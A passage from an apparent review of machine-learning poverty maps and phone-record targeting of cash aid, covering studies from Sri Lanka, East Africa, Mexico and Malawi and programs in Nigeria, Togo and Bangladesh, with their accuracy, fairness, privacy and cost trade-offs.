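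There may be a more serious leak, because Algama and colleagues could not establish whether the neural network that condensed the images had been trained on the poverty labels of the test divisions. If it had, the condensed images contained information about the right answers, and the 83% is too high. Only the combined model used those condensed images, so a leak could also explain some of its lead over the models that used a single kind of data.

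#### Places unlike their neighbours

Errors were larger in divisions that were richer or poorer than their surroundings. In the third of divisions whose asset scores differed most from the average of their eight nearest neighbours, the average error was 10.8% higher than in the third that differed least. But the relationship across all divisions was weak, with a rank correlation of 0.08, and the divisions that differed most include rich enclaves as well as poor ones, so this is only modest evidence that maps fail to show poor settlements in prosperous areas.

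One explanation is that satellite and phone data blur local contrasts, because a single phone tower may serve several communities. The researchers gave the model extra inputs describing how each division's geographic data differed from those of its neighbours, but this had almost no effect.

#### Poor in assets or short of consumption

All these results measure success against the asset index. Algama and colleagues compared the index with official estimates of consumption poverty for the 331 sub-districts, based on the 2012 census and a household survey from 2012 and 2013. Of the 25 sub-districts poorest by consumption, only 17 were also among the 25 poorest by the asset index. Even a model that reproduced the index perfectly would therefore miss 8 of the 25, or 32%.

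This gap matters more for an aid program than the choice of algorithm, and better images would not close it. Errors in the official estimates could account for some of the disagreement. The official estimates also share census data with the asset index, which probably makes the two agree more than independent measures would. Algama and colleagues did not test their model directly against consumption, and they warn that the 83% and the 17 out of 25 cannot be combined into one accuracy figure because they involve different area sizes and cut-offs.

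The index is also of little use for identifying the urban poor. All 1,925 divisions below the model's training cut-off are rural, so the model had no examples of poor urban communities to learn from. Its rank correlation was 0.52 within towns, compared with 0.76 in the countryside.

The study appeared in September 2026, but its data describe Sri Lanka in 2012 and 2013. The results show what such a model could do with census and phone data from about the same time, but not how well it would find poor communities today.

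### Can the errors be corrected?

More advanced spatial methods have not solved the problem. In *Spatial heterogeneity in machine learning-based poverty mapping*, Ru, Tennant and colleagues (2026) tested models in East Africa that let the relation between inputs and welfare vary from place to place. Overall accuracy improved, but the models still overestimated welfare in poor regions, rural areas and places that depend on a single industry. Accuracy improved only marginally in the areas where the models had done worst, and Ru and colleagues call for more training data from poor and rural places.

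Shrinkage itself is easier to correct. Ratledge and colleagues added a training penalty for the fifth of the wealth distribution with the largest average error. When Pettersson and colleagues tried this in their 2025 paper, the slope rose from 0.79 to 0.99, but R² fell to between 0.67 and 0.70. They also tested corrections that don't change the trained model. The simplest estimates the slope on held-out villages and stretches all predictions away from the mean to undo the shrinkage. Another, Tweedie's correction, adjusts each estimate according to how common similar estimates are. It raised the slope for averages over local government areas from 0.83 to 0.90 and reduced the typical error from 2.67 to 2.39 points on a 100-point index. In areas with at least 100 surveyed clusters, the slope reached 0.99.

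These methods suit averages better than decisions about single villages. Stretching the predictions leaves the villages in the same order, so it can't help an agency that pays a fixed number of them. If the agency instead pays every village below a fixed line, stretching can put too many below it, because it magnifies the random errors too. In the earlier example with an R² of 0.5, the stretched estimates would put 240 villages below the line instead of 79. Those 240 would include 108 of the 159 poor villages, about twice as many as without stretching, but also 132 that are not poor.

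Aiken and colleagues tested two ways to correct the split of aid between urban and rural places. Shifting the estimates so that the urban and rural averages matched the survey often helped, but it always moved aid toward rural places. This made the error worse in the Philippines and the United States and overshot the correct split in Mexico. Setting separate cut-offs for urban and rural places worked better and brought the simulated split close to the true one. Neither method helped much when the researchers had to predict from the images which places were urban, so an agency needs a reliable urban or rural classification for every place. Separate cut-offs also correct only the amount of aid each group gets, and errors in choosing places within a group remain.

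Gary Watmough's team wants models that officials and residents can inspect, according to *Using Earth Observation and Machine Learning for poverty mapping*, the University of Edinburgh's summary of the team's paper. Such a model would use recognizable features, such as building materials and road quality, instead of patterns that a network finds in raw pixels. An official who knew a village could then object if it got a high score because of a new road. That would help with individual mistakes, but a transparent model shrinks its predictions toward the mean just as an opaque one with the same R² does.

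### Survey-based maps err too

The usual alternative to a satellite map is small area estimation, which combines a survey with a census. In the most detailed form, statisticians use the survey to estimate how consumption depends on household traits, then simulate consumption for every household in the census. The simulation restores the variation that a plain prediction would remove, which limits shrinkage.

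Corral Rodas, Henderson and Segovia Juarez (2023) compared the two approaches in *Poverty Mapping in the Age of Machine Learning*. They treated a very large Mexican survey from 2015 as a complete census and drew 500 smaller samples from it, as the World Bank's *Can machine learning help us create a better poverty map?* describes. They could then check each method against the true local poverty rates. Most studies instead check against a sample's own local estimates, which are so noisy that the comparison can favour the wrong method.

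Machine learning rivalled the traditional maps when it had good data, such as local averages from the census. With only public geographic data, which is closest to what most satellite maps use, it did poorly and was no better at targeting. The 2025 journal version, *Poverty mapping in the age of machine learning*, adds that machine learning gave more biased estimates than the traditional methods did with the same inputs, especially for the poorest areas.

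The traditional maps are also estimates and can be wrong. Dang, Do and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Alternative Approaches to Small Area Estimation of Poverty* that one standard method, which uses area averages, lost accuracy when samples were small or unrepresentative. In Mexico, using the survey's weights without rescaling them greatly reduced the accuracy of some models, and no method was best everywhere. These maps also need a census, which may be many years old.

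In *How Accurate Is a Poverty Map Based on Remote Sensing Data?*, van der Weide, Blankespoor and colleagues (2022) made two poverty maps of Malawi, one from a survey and a census and the other from the same survey and satellite data. The maps showed the same broad geography of poverty but sometimes disagreed sharply about particular places. The researchers conclude that satellite-based maps may work well for comparing groups of areas but may be less reliable for specific small ones.

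## Nigeria: choosing wards for cash transfers from a satellite map

In 2021, Nigeria's government used a satellite-based wealth map to choose the city wards where it would offer emergency cash. In simulations, choosing wards with the map sent more of the money to poor people than choosing them with a recent household survey. But nobody has measured how many of the people who received the cash were poor.

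### The problem in 2020

COVID-19 lockdowns cost many city dwellers their daily earnings, and Nigeria's government had no list of them. Its registry of poor households was mostly rural, and officials could not go door to door in a pandemic. The usual poverty map needs a census, and the country's last one was in 2006, according to the World Bank's *Using Big Data and machine learning to locate the poor in Nigeria*.

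Nigeria has 37 states (counting the capital territory), 774 local government areas and 8,808 wards. The 2018 Demographic and Health Survey interviewed 40,427 households in only 13.8% of the wards. It was representative only for whole states, which average more than five million people. The government was working with the World Bank on an emergency program and asked researchers for help. *Geographic microtargeting of social assistance with high-resolution poverty maps* (Smythe and Blumenstock, 2022) tested whether a satellite map could fill these gaps in the survey data.

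### How the test worked

The map was Chi and colleagues' Relative Wealth Index. Smythe and Blumenstock averaged the index over the 2.4-kilometre squares in each ward, giving more weight to squares with more people.

They compared it with what the government could have done using the 2018 survey alone. A surveyed ward got the average asset score of its interviewed households. An unsurveyed ward got the average for households elsewhere in its local government area or, if there were none, elsewhere in its state.

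The National Living Standards Survey of 2018 and 2019, which covered 22,110 households, served as ground truth. The researchers had used none of its data for either method. The simulated program ranked the wards from poorest to richest and paid every household in the poorest wards until the money ran out.

The main test used only the 464 wards that both surveys had visited, about 5% of the total. A real government would have lacked survey data for 86.2% of wards, so the researchers hid the 2018 figures for that share of the 464 and filled them in from the surrounding area. They repeated this 1,000 times, choosing the hidden wards at random each time, and reported the median result.

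This design favours the map somewhat, because the map's training data included households from all 464 wards, while the survey method lost most of that information. The advantage was probably small, because the map's correlation with the ground truth was 0.79 in wards that the 2018 survey had visited and 0.76 in wards it had not. The map also performed better when the comparison included all 2,016 wards in the ground-truth survey, most of which the 2018 survey had not visited.

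The definition of poverty matters more. In the ground-truth survey, 40.5% of people consumed less than the national poverty line of $1.05 a day, and 8.2% consumed less than half of it. But the map predicts assets, so Smythe and Blumenstock counted the 40.5% of households with the lowest asset scores as poor and the lowest 8.2% as extremely poor. The results show how well each method finds households with few assets. As the Sri Lankan comparison showed, the places poorest in assets are not always the poorest in consumption.

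### How much of the money reached the poor

The AUC, which here measures how well ward rank separates poor from non-poor households, was 0.87 for the map and 0.81 for the survey method. In wards where the 2018 survey had collected data, the survey method also scored 0.87. The map was no more accurate in those wards, so its advantage came from covering every ward.

The researchers also calculated the share of transfers that would reach the intended group if the budget covered a tenth of that group. The "best case" columns show the result of choosing areas using the ground-truth survey itself.

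| Areas chosen | Poor: survey | Poor: map | Poor: best case | Extremely poor: survey | Extremely poor: map | Extremely poor: best case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| States | 0.80 | 0.68 | 0.81 | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.28 |
| Local government areas | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.55 |
| Wards | 0.79 | 0.92 | 1.00 | 0.31 | 0.41 | 0.98 |

The survey did better than the map for whole states, as expected, because its designers drew the sample to represent states. The map did better only for smaller areas. A program that targets smaller areas can skip the richer parts of a poor state, but it needs an estimate for each area.

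### Why one error fell by 62% and the other by 1.4%

Smythe and Blumenstock converted these shares into headcounts for a program paying about 7.3 million people, a tenth of Nigeria's 73.5 million poor. The last column shows what choosing individuals perfectly would achieve.

| Millions of people | Survey | Map | Perfect choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor and paid | 5.79 | 6.75 | 7.35 |
| Not poor but paid | 1.56 | 0.60 | 0 |
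| Poor but not paid | 67.70 | 66.74 | 66.14 |

With a fixed budget, moving a payment from a non-poor person to a poor one reduces both the number of non-poor people paid and the number of poor people left out by one. Using the map instead of the survey method moved 963,118 payments in this way. This cut the number of non-poor people paid by 62%, from 1.56 million, but the number of poor people left out by only 1.4%, from 67.7 million.

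The second percentage is small because the program is small. Even perfect targeting would leave out 90% of the poor, compared with 90.8% for the map and 92.1% for the survey. The map prevented 62% of the survey's avoidable exclusions. The government would have needed a bigger budget to reach most of the other 66 million people.

### The limit on paying whole areas

A program that pays every household in the wards it selects will miss poor families in richer wards and pay some families who are not poor, even if its map is perfectly accurate. If 60 of every 100 households in a selected ward are poor, 40 of every 100 payments there go to households that are not.

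Smythe and Blumenstock estimated this ceiling by using the ground-truth survey both to choose the wards and to judge the choice. This gave an AUC of 0.93, so the map closed half the gap between the survey method and the ceiling. The true ceiling is probably lower. The survey interviewed about 11 households per ward on average, so some wards looked uniformly poor only because of who happened to be interviewed. The simulation selected those wards and then used the same interviews to score the selection. This is the "choosing on error" form of Goodhart's law, and it helps explain the implausible best-case figures of 1.00 and 0.98 for wards.

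The limit is tighter for the extremely poor, who are few and live all over the country. If a program meant for them used the map, 59% of its money would go to other people. For some larger programs of this kind, with 11.8 to 25.7 million recipients, the map did no better than the survey.

### Which groups gained and lost

Smythe and Blumenstock also grouped households by the sex, age, religion and language of the household head. They simulated a program that paid 10% of the population and compared each group's share of the households paid with its share of poor households.

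Even in the best case, Hausa speakers, who make up 40% of Nigerians, got more than their share, and Igbo speakers, who make up 11%, got less. Households headed by women got less than their share under every method. The researchers think the likely reason is that groups are concentrated in different areas, so choosing areas also partly means choosing among groups.

The map and the survey method produced disparities of similar size and direction, and the confidence intervals overlapped for every group. The researchers therefore found no evidence that the map made targeting less fair. But both methods underserved households headed by women, and with only 464 wards the test could have missed moderate differences between the two methods.

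### From the map to payments

In January 2021, Nigeria's vice president, Yemi Osinbajo, launched the Rapid Response Register, a new list of poor city households. In his speech, *Launch Of The Rapid Response Register (RRR)*, he described how satellite data and machine learning had been used to select the wards. The government promised one million households 5,000 naira (about $12) a month for six months, according to Nairametrics' *FG launches Rapid Response Register (RRR) for urban poor affected by pandemic* (2021).

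Officials used the map to pick 1,163 of the poorest urban wards, which together had more than 20 million residents. The World Bank's *Nigeria National Social Safety Net Program-Scale Up*, an appraisal from late 2021, describes the next steps. Cell towers sent text messages to phones in the chosen wards, and residents had 10 days to register by dialling a code. An official then visited each applicant to check their details. Registration opened in June 2021 and brought in 1.75 million successful applications within a few months.

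Sources give different dates for the start of payments. Smythe and Blumenstock give mid-January 2021. *G2Px in Nigeria*, a World Bank case study by Webster, Ubah and Pulver, dates the start of a pilot in Lagos and Abuja to March. According to the appraisal, about a million households were still expected to begin receiving money around the end of November. Probably the register launched in January and large-scale payments began much later.

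The case study describes a slow rollout. The texts reached people as far as nine hours' travel from the chosen wards, and some of them applied. Many residents thought the messages were a scam. Each visit took 10 to 15 minutes plus travel, and people were often not at home. By May 2022, 15 months after the pilot began, the program had paid 700,000 recipients.

Officials had planned to choose among applicants using information from the visits, such as signs of poverty in the home. But so few people responded that the pilot eventually paid everyone who applied. This can't apply to the whole register, which by then held 6.8 million people, 2.1 million of them verified. Privacy rules also prevented the government from screening applicants by their phone records or bank balances. Within a ward, the money therefore went to whoever had a phone, trusted the message and completed the process.

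### Simulated and delivered results

The simulation behind the 92% figure covered both towns and countryside, but the payments went to urban wards, so the figure does not describe the people who were paid. Smythe and Blumenstock evaluated urban areas separately in a supplement. According to the World Bank appraisal, only 17% of Nigeria's roughly 83 million poor people, or about 14 million, lived in towns in 2019. The chosen wards had over 20 million residents, so even if every poor city dweller had lived there, at most 70% of the residents would have been poor.

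This calculation uses pre-pandemic poverty levels, but the program was also meant for people who had just lost their earnings. The map could not show where they were, because it was trained on surveys done before the pandemic. Two streets with similar houses look the same from above even if the market where one street's residents work has closed.

The simulation also paid every household in a chosen ward. At about four people per household, the 1,163 wards had nearly five million households, but the program had money for only one million, so it mattered a great deal who applied. About 15% of city residents lived in households without a mobile phone, and they may have been poorer than their neighbours. Officials also tended to pay household members who already had bank accounts, which Webster and colleagues think may have favoured men.

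The pilot's actual inclusion and exclusion errors are unknown because no monitoring data has been found. The closest thing to a field result is about registration rather than payment. In *Scaling Up Social Assistance Where Data Is Scarce*, Okamura, Ohlenburg and Tesliuc compared the new register with the older registry, for which communities nominate poor households, and found the two about equally good at identifying the poor. They also note that emergency programs of this kind lack rigorous evaluations after the fact.

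Smythe and Blumenstock write in their summary that the approach distributed benefits to "millions of the extreme poor". 700,000 payments could have helped about three million people, counting everyone in the recipients' households. But there is no evidence that most of them were extremely poor, and even in the simulation, most of the money in a program for the extremely poor went to other people.

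Scoring wards instead of households reduced the risk in Nigeria that families would hide assets to qualify. A family can lower its own score by hiding a television from an enumerator, but it cannot noticeably lower its ward's average. Under this kind of rule, it is easier to cheat by claiming an address in a chosen ward, which the home visits would help to catch.

### What followed

By December 2022 the register held 2.7 million verified households, according to the World Bank's *Implementation Status & Results Report* (2022). The government then made the register part of a much larger program supported by an $800 million World Bank loan. In October 2023, after ending fuel subsidies, it promised 75,000 naira in three payments to each of 15 million households.

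Tunji (2024), in *Nigerians living in urban cities make up 83% of beneficiaries*, reported that about three million households had received money by May 2024. Some 2.5 million of them were urban and 700,000 rural, although official figures put about 106 million of Nigeria's poor in the countryside and 27 million in towns. Officials had used the map to choose among urban wards, not between town and country, so it did not cause this imbalance. By then, the program's targeting system had covered 1,652 urban wards. The World Bank's team recommended suspending field activities after one staff member died in a road accident and another was murdered.

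Later criticism was mostly about the payments themselves. Nigeria's auditor general examined 33.75 billion naira in transfers to 3.3 million households in 2023 and could not establish whether the recipients were genuine, according to allAfrica's *67.2m Nigerians Covered By Cash Transfers Amid Transparency Questions* (2026). President Bola Tinubu suspended the responsible minister, Betta Edu, after reports that she had authorized a transfer of 585 million naira to a private account.

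The program had reached 10.4 million households by August 2026, and the World Bank estimated that 81% of them were in the poorer 60% of the population. Random selection would have put 60% of them there, and that cutoff is much easier to meet than the poverty line in the simulation. The newspaper Leadership reported a World Bank finding that 56% of beneficiaries of Nigeria's safety-net spending as a whole are poor, but they receive 44% of the benefits because large poor families get the same flat payment as small ones. Both findings include many households that officials chose without the satellite map, so neither measures how well the map worked.

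## Togo and Bangladesh: choosing people by their phone records

Nigeria used its map to select city wards, and residents then had to apply. Togo's government also selected areas by satellite, but it used phone records to decide which people there to pay. The phone model identified 47% of the poorest people in those areas, more than any other method available to the government in 2020. In a later program in Bangladesh, using phone records identified only 32% of the poorest households, while a proxy means test would have identified 52%.

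### How Novissi chose people

Togo has about 8 million people, and more than half of them live below the international poverty line. When lockdowns began in the spring of 2020, the government had no social registry (a list of households and their living conditions). The last census, in 2011, had not collected data on wealth. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid* (Aiken, Bellue and colleagues, 2022) describes how officials and researchers managed without a registry.

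The government did have a voter registry, updated in late 2019, that listed the home area and occupation of 3.6 million people. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi ("solidarity" in the Ewé language), a cash program that ran entirely by phone. People registered by dialling a code from any basic phone and giving their voter ID, and the payment arrived in an account with their phone operator. The first phase paid about 510,000 informal workers in and around the capital, Lomé.

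The government then wanted to reach poor villagers, with funding from GiveDirectly, a charity that gives people cash. Officials decided to pay people in the 100 poorest of Togo's 397 cantons, its smallest administrative units. To rank the cantons, the researchers averaged Chi and colleagues' Relative Wealth Index over each canton's population. They then chose people within those cantons as follows:

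1. In September 2020, interviewers phoned subscribers who seemed, from their phone records, to live in eligible cantons. They collected 8,915 usable interviews about households and their possessions.
2. The researchers used the answers to calculate a proxy means test score for each respondent.
3. They linked each respondent to seven months of records from Togo's two operators, condensed into roughly 1,000 features. These covered contacts, night calls, data use, mobile money and the places where calls were made.
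4. They trained a model made of many small decision trees to predict the score from the features.
5. They ran the model on all subscribers. The World Bank's *Prioritizing the poorest and most vulnerable in West Africa* (2021) puts the number at 5.7 million people, or 70% of the population.

Villagers still had to register, and the budget covered the 29% of registrants with the lowest predicted scores. Women received about $15.50 a month and men $13, for five months, according to J-PAL, a research network that studies anti-poverty programs. Its page *Using machine learning and mobile phone data* reports that 138,500 people were enrolled this way. Novissi had paid 819,972 people by March 2021, most of them in the earlier urban phase, according to *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer* (Debenedetti, 2021).

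### Two tests of the phone model

Aiken and colleagues compared the phone model with other selection methods in two settings. In both, each method picked 29% of the sample, and the researchers counted how many of the poorest 29% it had found. Because the two groups are the same size, the exclusion error (the share of the poorest 29% that a method missed) is also the share of payments that went to people outside the poorest 29%.

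The rural test used the 8,915 phone interviews and reproduced the choice the government faced. The national test simulated a nationwide program. It used 4,171 households whose consumption had been recorded in a 2018–2019 survey and whose phone numbers the researchers could match to call records.

| Method | Rural AUC | Rural exclusion error | National AUC | National exclusion error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
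| Phone model | 0.70 | 53% | 0.73 | 50% |
| Poorest occupations first | 0.61 | 59% | 0.69 | 48% |
| Poorest prefectures (larger districts) | 0.64 | 61% | 0.66 | 55% |
| Poorest cantons, by satellite map | 0.59 | 67% | 0.68 | 52% |
| Lowest spending on calls and texts | 0.57 | 68% | 0.63 | 60% |
| Lottery | 0.50 | 70% | 0.50 | 71% |
| Informal workers (Novissi's first rule) | 0.45 | 78% | 0.46 | 76% |
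| Asset index | 0.55 | 70% | 0.75 | 46% |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | not tested | not tested | 0.81 | 40% |
| Proxy means test | not tested | not tested | 0.85 | 37% |

The government could not have used the last three methods in 2020, because they need information about every household. Among the feasible methods, the phone model had the lowest rural exclusion error, at 53% compared with 59% to 78% for the others. Novissi's original rule would have done worse than a lottery. The paper's abstract gives the gain over choosing by area as 4% to 21%, but these are relative reductions. The 21% is the fall from 67% to 53% in the rural test, or 14 percentage points.

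The phone model had its largest advantage over the satellite map within the 100 cantons. They were all already poor, so ranking them again by satellite did little to separate their residents. Across the whole country, where places differ more, the phone model beat the map by only 2 points, and a rule that paid farm workers first did slightly better than either.

More than half of the rural payments would have gone to people outside the poorest 29%. But about 76% of the people in the rural survey had proxy means test scores below the international poverty line of the time, $1.90 a day, so many of the errors would have meant paying a poor person instead of a poorer one.

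The proxy means test's AUC of 0.85 is a best case, because the researchers fitted and tested the formula on the same survey, while a government would normally apply an older formula. The phone model also benefited from a survey completed just before the payments began. With data about 18 months old, it lost nearly as much accuracy as it had gained over choosing by area.

### What "poor" meant in the rural test

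The phone interviews were too short to measure consumption, so the rural test used a proxy means test as its ground truth. Its 12 traits explained about 48% of the variation in consumption nationally. Even a formula fitted specifically to rural households explained only 17% of the variation among them. The 53% error therefore measures how well phone records reproduced a formula's ranking, and that ranking only weakly predicted which villagers consumed least.

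The formula also counted the prefecture where a person lived. Aiken and colleagues point out that this favoured the method that chose whole prefectures. It probably favoured the phone model too, because the places where people made calls were among its most informative features. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.35 with the formula's scores when it used only those location features, compared with 0.41 when it used all its features.

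The researchers checked whether this choice of ground truth explained the phone model's lead. In the national simulation, replacing consumption with the proxy means test made every method look more accurate but hardly changed how the phone model compared with the others. The comparison between methods is therefore more trustworthy than the error rate. The researchers had planned a large in-person survey for early 2021, but a new wave of COVID-19 forced them to postpone it indefinitely.

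Neither test shows whether the model found people whom the pandemic had made poor. J-PAL reports that in a later study of four countries, phone records predicted lasting conditions such as asset wealth better than changeable ones such as food security. It also reports that Novissi's payments improved food security and mental health, so the cash helped recipients whether or not they were the poorest.

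### Measuring welfare instead of counting errors

An exclusion error counts the same whether the person left out is just below the cut-off or close to starving. Aiken and colleagues therefore also estimated how much good the money would do under each method. They added up everyone's utility, a number standing for how well off a person is:

U = Σ (yᵢ + bᵢ)^(1−ρ) / (1−ρ)

Here yᵢ is person i's consumption before the program and bᵢ is the payment. The function is concave, so each additional dollar adds less utility than the one before, and ρ sets how quickly that utility falls. The researchers set ρ to 3, so each dollar of a small payment is worth 1/y³. A dollar is then worth eight times as much to someone living on $1 a day as to someone living on $2. Missing a person who lives on $0.60 a day loses about seven times as much utility as missing one who lives on $1.15, although each counts as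 one exclusion error.

The researchers fixed the budget at $4 million for 154,238 registrants and varied the share of people paid. Paying everyone would give each person about $26, paying 29% would give $89, and paying 10% would give $259. Paying a small share misses many poor people and gives recipients sums so large that the last dollars add little, while paying a large share sends more of the money to people who need it less. Total utility peaks between these extremes, and the height of the peak is the most a targeting method can achieve with that budget.

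In the rural test, the phone model reached the highest peak welfare. In the national simulation, its peak was about the same as when choosing by area or by asset index, so having a slightly lower exclusion error than choosing by area did brought almost no gain in welfare. Every method did better than paying everyone if the share of people paid was well chosen.

Choosing ρ for the calculation is a value judgement, and a lower ρ would give less weight to mistakes about the very poor. In the rural test, the calculation also used proxy means test scores instead of actual consumption. These scores are compressed toward the mean, which made the poorest people look less poor than they were, so the calculation probably understated the benefit of identifying them.

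### People the model never scored

The accuracy figures cover only people with phone records. To receive money, a villager had to meet six conditions, and Aiken and colleagues estimated how many people met each one:

- 83% to 98% of adults were registered to vote.
- 50% to 85% had a phone, depending on whether the count covers rural individuals or all people in households with a phone.
- 72% to 97% of registrants had used their SIM card, which gives a phone its number, recently enough to have a score.
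- 35% to 46% of voters in the eligible cantons tried to register.
- 72% of those who tried succeeded, after an average of four attempts.
- The model correctly selected 47% of the poorest people.

These groups overlap, so multiplying all six figures would exaggerate the losses. But registration alone excluded more people than the model did. About 40% of eligible voters tried to register and 72% of those succeeded, so only 29% of eligible voters registered. The model identified 61% of the poor people who registered. If the poorest voters registered at the same rate as everyone else, about 18% of them would have been paid. The true figure could be lower, because up to 27% of registrations came from SIM cards without a score.

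In the 2018 and 2019 survey, 71% of rural men had a phone but only 33% of rural women did. A woman could register on someone else's phone with her own SIM card, but if she had hardly used the card, it might not have a score. Households that gave the survey a phone number consumed an average of $2.56 per person a day, compared with $1.75 for those that gave none. Some households may have declined to share a number, but the gap suggests that the tests left out many of the people most in need. Pritadrajati warns that a model can become more accurate on average and still miss the same households.

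The researchers' fairness audit covered only household heads with matched phone records, so it could not detect any unfairness caused by the gap in phone ownership. It compared each group's share of payments with its share of the poor, and each household's predicted rank with its true rank. The researchers found no sign that the phone model wrongly excluded women more often than men, and only small differences by ethnicity, religion and age. Choosing recipients by area produced the largest disparities.

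### Bangladesh: phones, a household survey and the neighbours

*Scalable Targeting of Social Protection* (Aiken, Ashraf and colleagues, 2025) compared phone records with a proxy means test and with the judgement of local people in three sub-districts of Cox's Bazar, in southern Bangladesh, which host many Rohingya refugees. GiveDirectly and the government used phone records to choose 22,000 households there and paid each about $300. The program was meant for the poorest 21%.

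The researchers measured the consumption of 5,006 households. They trained the phone model and the proxy means test on three quarters of them, tested both on the remaining quarter, and repeated this 100 times with different random splits. For the community method, they invited 12 to 25 residents of each neighbourhood to a meeting. The residents arranged cards for all the local households along a string, from poorest to richest, knowing that the poorest 20% would receive a small payment.

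| Method | Share of the poorest 21% found | AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Proxy means test | 52% | 0.82 |
| Ten-question poverty scorecard | 42% | 0.75 |
| Asset index | 40% | 0.73 |
| Phone model | 32% | 0.61 |
| Private ratings by neighbours and the household itself | 31% | 0.66 |
| Community meeting | 26% | 0.58 |
| Poorest areas, by map | 24% | 0.55 |
| Lottery | 21% | 0.50 |

A lottery finds 21%, so the phone model closed only about 14% of the gap between a lottery and perfect selection. The proxy means test closed 39%. In Togo's national simulation, the phone model had closed 30%.

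Phone records were harder to use in Cox's Bazar because it is small and its households are more alike, so where people live does little to predict how poor they are. The most informative phone feature, the average amount of credit a person added at a time, had a correlation of just 0.19 with consumption. The Bangladeshi test was also stricter because it ranked the 6% of households without usable phone records last instead of leaving them out. But households without phones were not poorer than the rest, so excluding them mattered less than in Togo.

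The proxy means test used 45 traits, including some that a family could easily hide, such as cash on hand, so the researchers expect a test used in a real program to do slightly worse. Adding the phone features to the test did not improve it.

The community meetings ranked households only within their own neighbourhoods, so judging the meetings across the whole area may seem unfair. When the researchers instead looked for the poorest 21% within each neighbourhood, the phone model's lead over the meetings shrank, with the model finding 28% of these households and the meetings 26%. The proxy means test found 43%. Residents may also have been judging something other than consumption, since they were more likely to choose widows and widowers. But the proxy means test still did better than the meetings when the ground truth was how poor households considered themselves.

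### Consent, data protection and complaints

Phone records reveal more than poverty. Those in Togo also included the size of mobile money payments. *Expanding Perspectives on Data Privacy* (2024), a study of rural Togo, notes that researchers have used phone records to follow people's movements after disasters in Haiti and Nepal and to predict the spread of disease in Kenya.

In Togo, the researchers replaced phone numbers with codes and stored the data on secure university servers. They acknowledge that someone with access to such data can often still identify some people in it. They obtained informed consent from survey respondents before linking their answers to their phone records. The article does not mention consent from the millions of other subscribers whom the model scored.

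The Bangladeshi program had stronger privacy protections. Households had to agree before the researchers could use their records. The phone operators calculated 1,578 summary features on their own premises, so the researchers, GiveDirectly and the government never saw the raw records. The researchers trained the model on anonymized data, using an isolated server at a government agency. Once the model had selected households, the agency sent their coded phone numbers to the operators, who decoded them and passed them to GiveDirectly for payment.

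Neither paper describes how someone could appeal against a phone-based score. An appeal would be difficult because, while a family can show an official that its roof is thatch rather than tin, it cannot easily dispute a score calculated from a thousand features of its calls. In October 2024, Aiken and colleagues asked 1,100 households in Bangladesh how they thought the program had chosen people. They published ten randomly selected answers, and all ten respondents said they did not know how the phone-based selection worked.

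The phone-based selection was more accurate than the community meetings, but only 45% of respondents considered it fair, compared with 79% for the meetings. These ratings are not directly comparable, because the meetings were public and the payments based on them were more recent and only about $9 per household.

### When a less accurate method does more good

Screening uses money that could have gone to poor families. In Bangladesh, a proxy means test would have cost about $1.25 per household, and community meetings cost $2.33. Scoring one more phone number costs almost nothing. Both the phone model and the proxy means test need a consumption survey for training, and that survey cost $46,600.

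Aiken and colleagues added these costs to the utility function used in the Togo study. They subtracted the cost of screening from the budget, divided the rest among the selected households, and expressed the gain as a share of what perfect selection would achieve at no cost.

| | Bangladesh | Togo |
|---|---|---|
| Budget per household screened | $50 | $24 |
| Payment after a proxy means test | $229 | $78 |
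| Payment after phone-based selection | $236 | $82 |
| Gain from the proxy means test | 58.5% | 65.7% |
| Gain from phone-based selection | 45.1% | 68.1% |
| Gain from community meetings | 38.8% | not tested |
| Gain from a lottery | 32.6% | 34.9% |

In Bangladesh, the program would have done more good with a proxy means test than with the phone model it used. In Togo, the phone model did slightly better, which is surprising because the proxy means test found many more of the poorest households and reduced each payment by only $4. One possible reason is that, with ρ at 3, total welfare depends heavily on a few extremely poor households. But the proxy means test did better in Togo when the program paid less than about 25% of households. The paper may also understate the phone model's advantage in Togo, because it gives the screening cost as $4.00 per household, while its total screening cost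 of $311,650 matches $1.25 per household.

The choice depends mainly on the budget per household screened. At $4 per household, the median cost in published studies, screening takes 40% of a $10 budget but only 4% of a $100 budget. At that cost, choosing people by their phone records did more good when the budget was below $15 per household with Bangladesh's accuracy, or below $51 with Togo's.

The researchers then compared these cut-offs with the cash assistance budgets of 95 countries. Ten countries spend less than $15 per household, and another 19 spend between $15 and $51. The paper's headline claim that phone records would be best for up to 30% of countries' programs counts both groups, so it assumes that phone records work as well elsewhere as they did in Togo. With Bangladesh's accuracy, the share is about 10%.

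The calculation also treats each country's whole budget as one program. A single large program in Bangladesh has between $0.73 and $7.59 per household in the country, and at that budget phone data is the better choice. All the programs together have about $46 per household, and at that budget a proxy means test is better, by Bangladesh's own figures. A government that screens households once and shares the results among its programs can therefore afford a better method than one that screens separately for each program.

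The near-zero cost of phone-based screening also depends on not visiting people. In Bangladesh, enumerators visited about 106,000 households to register them and collect their phone numbers. The $1.25 estimate for a proxy means test is based on the cost of those visits, but the estimate for the phone model excludes it. A program could ask for consent by phone during registration, but it would then miss people who cannot complete the process, as Novissi did.

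The comparison also leaves out the value of people's time, which would raise the cost of a proxy means test by about 9% and nearly double the cost of community meetings for those who attend. Nor does it account for governments using the results of a household survey for several years, which spreads the cost but means relying on older data. Neither study tested whether people would change how they use their phones to qualify, and Pritadrajati notes that little is known about how people respond to eligibility decisions made by algorithms.

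Phones can also save time, which matters in an emergency. J-PAL reports that in a 2025 pilot in Mzuzu, Malawi, digital selection cut the time needed to deliver aid from nine months to three and a half and reduced operating costs by 40%.

The best choice can change quickly as a program's budget changes. In December 2025, Togo's government launched a nationwide cash program for more than 700,000 households with a budget of 3.5 billion CFA francs (roughly $6 million), according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households* (2025). Togo has about 2.4 million households, so screening them all at $4 each would cost more than the entire budget. allAfrica's *Togo* (2026) reports that the government's main program against extreme poverty will receive 31.56 billion francs in 2027, almost nine times as much as in 2026. Even if all of that went to cash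 payments, the budget would be roughly $24 for each household in the country. At that level, phone records are the better choice under Togo's accuracy figures, but a proxy means test is better under Bangladesh's.

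## How fast poverty models go out of date

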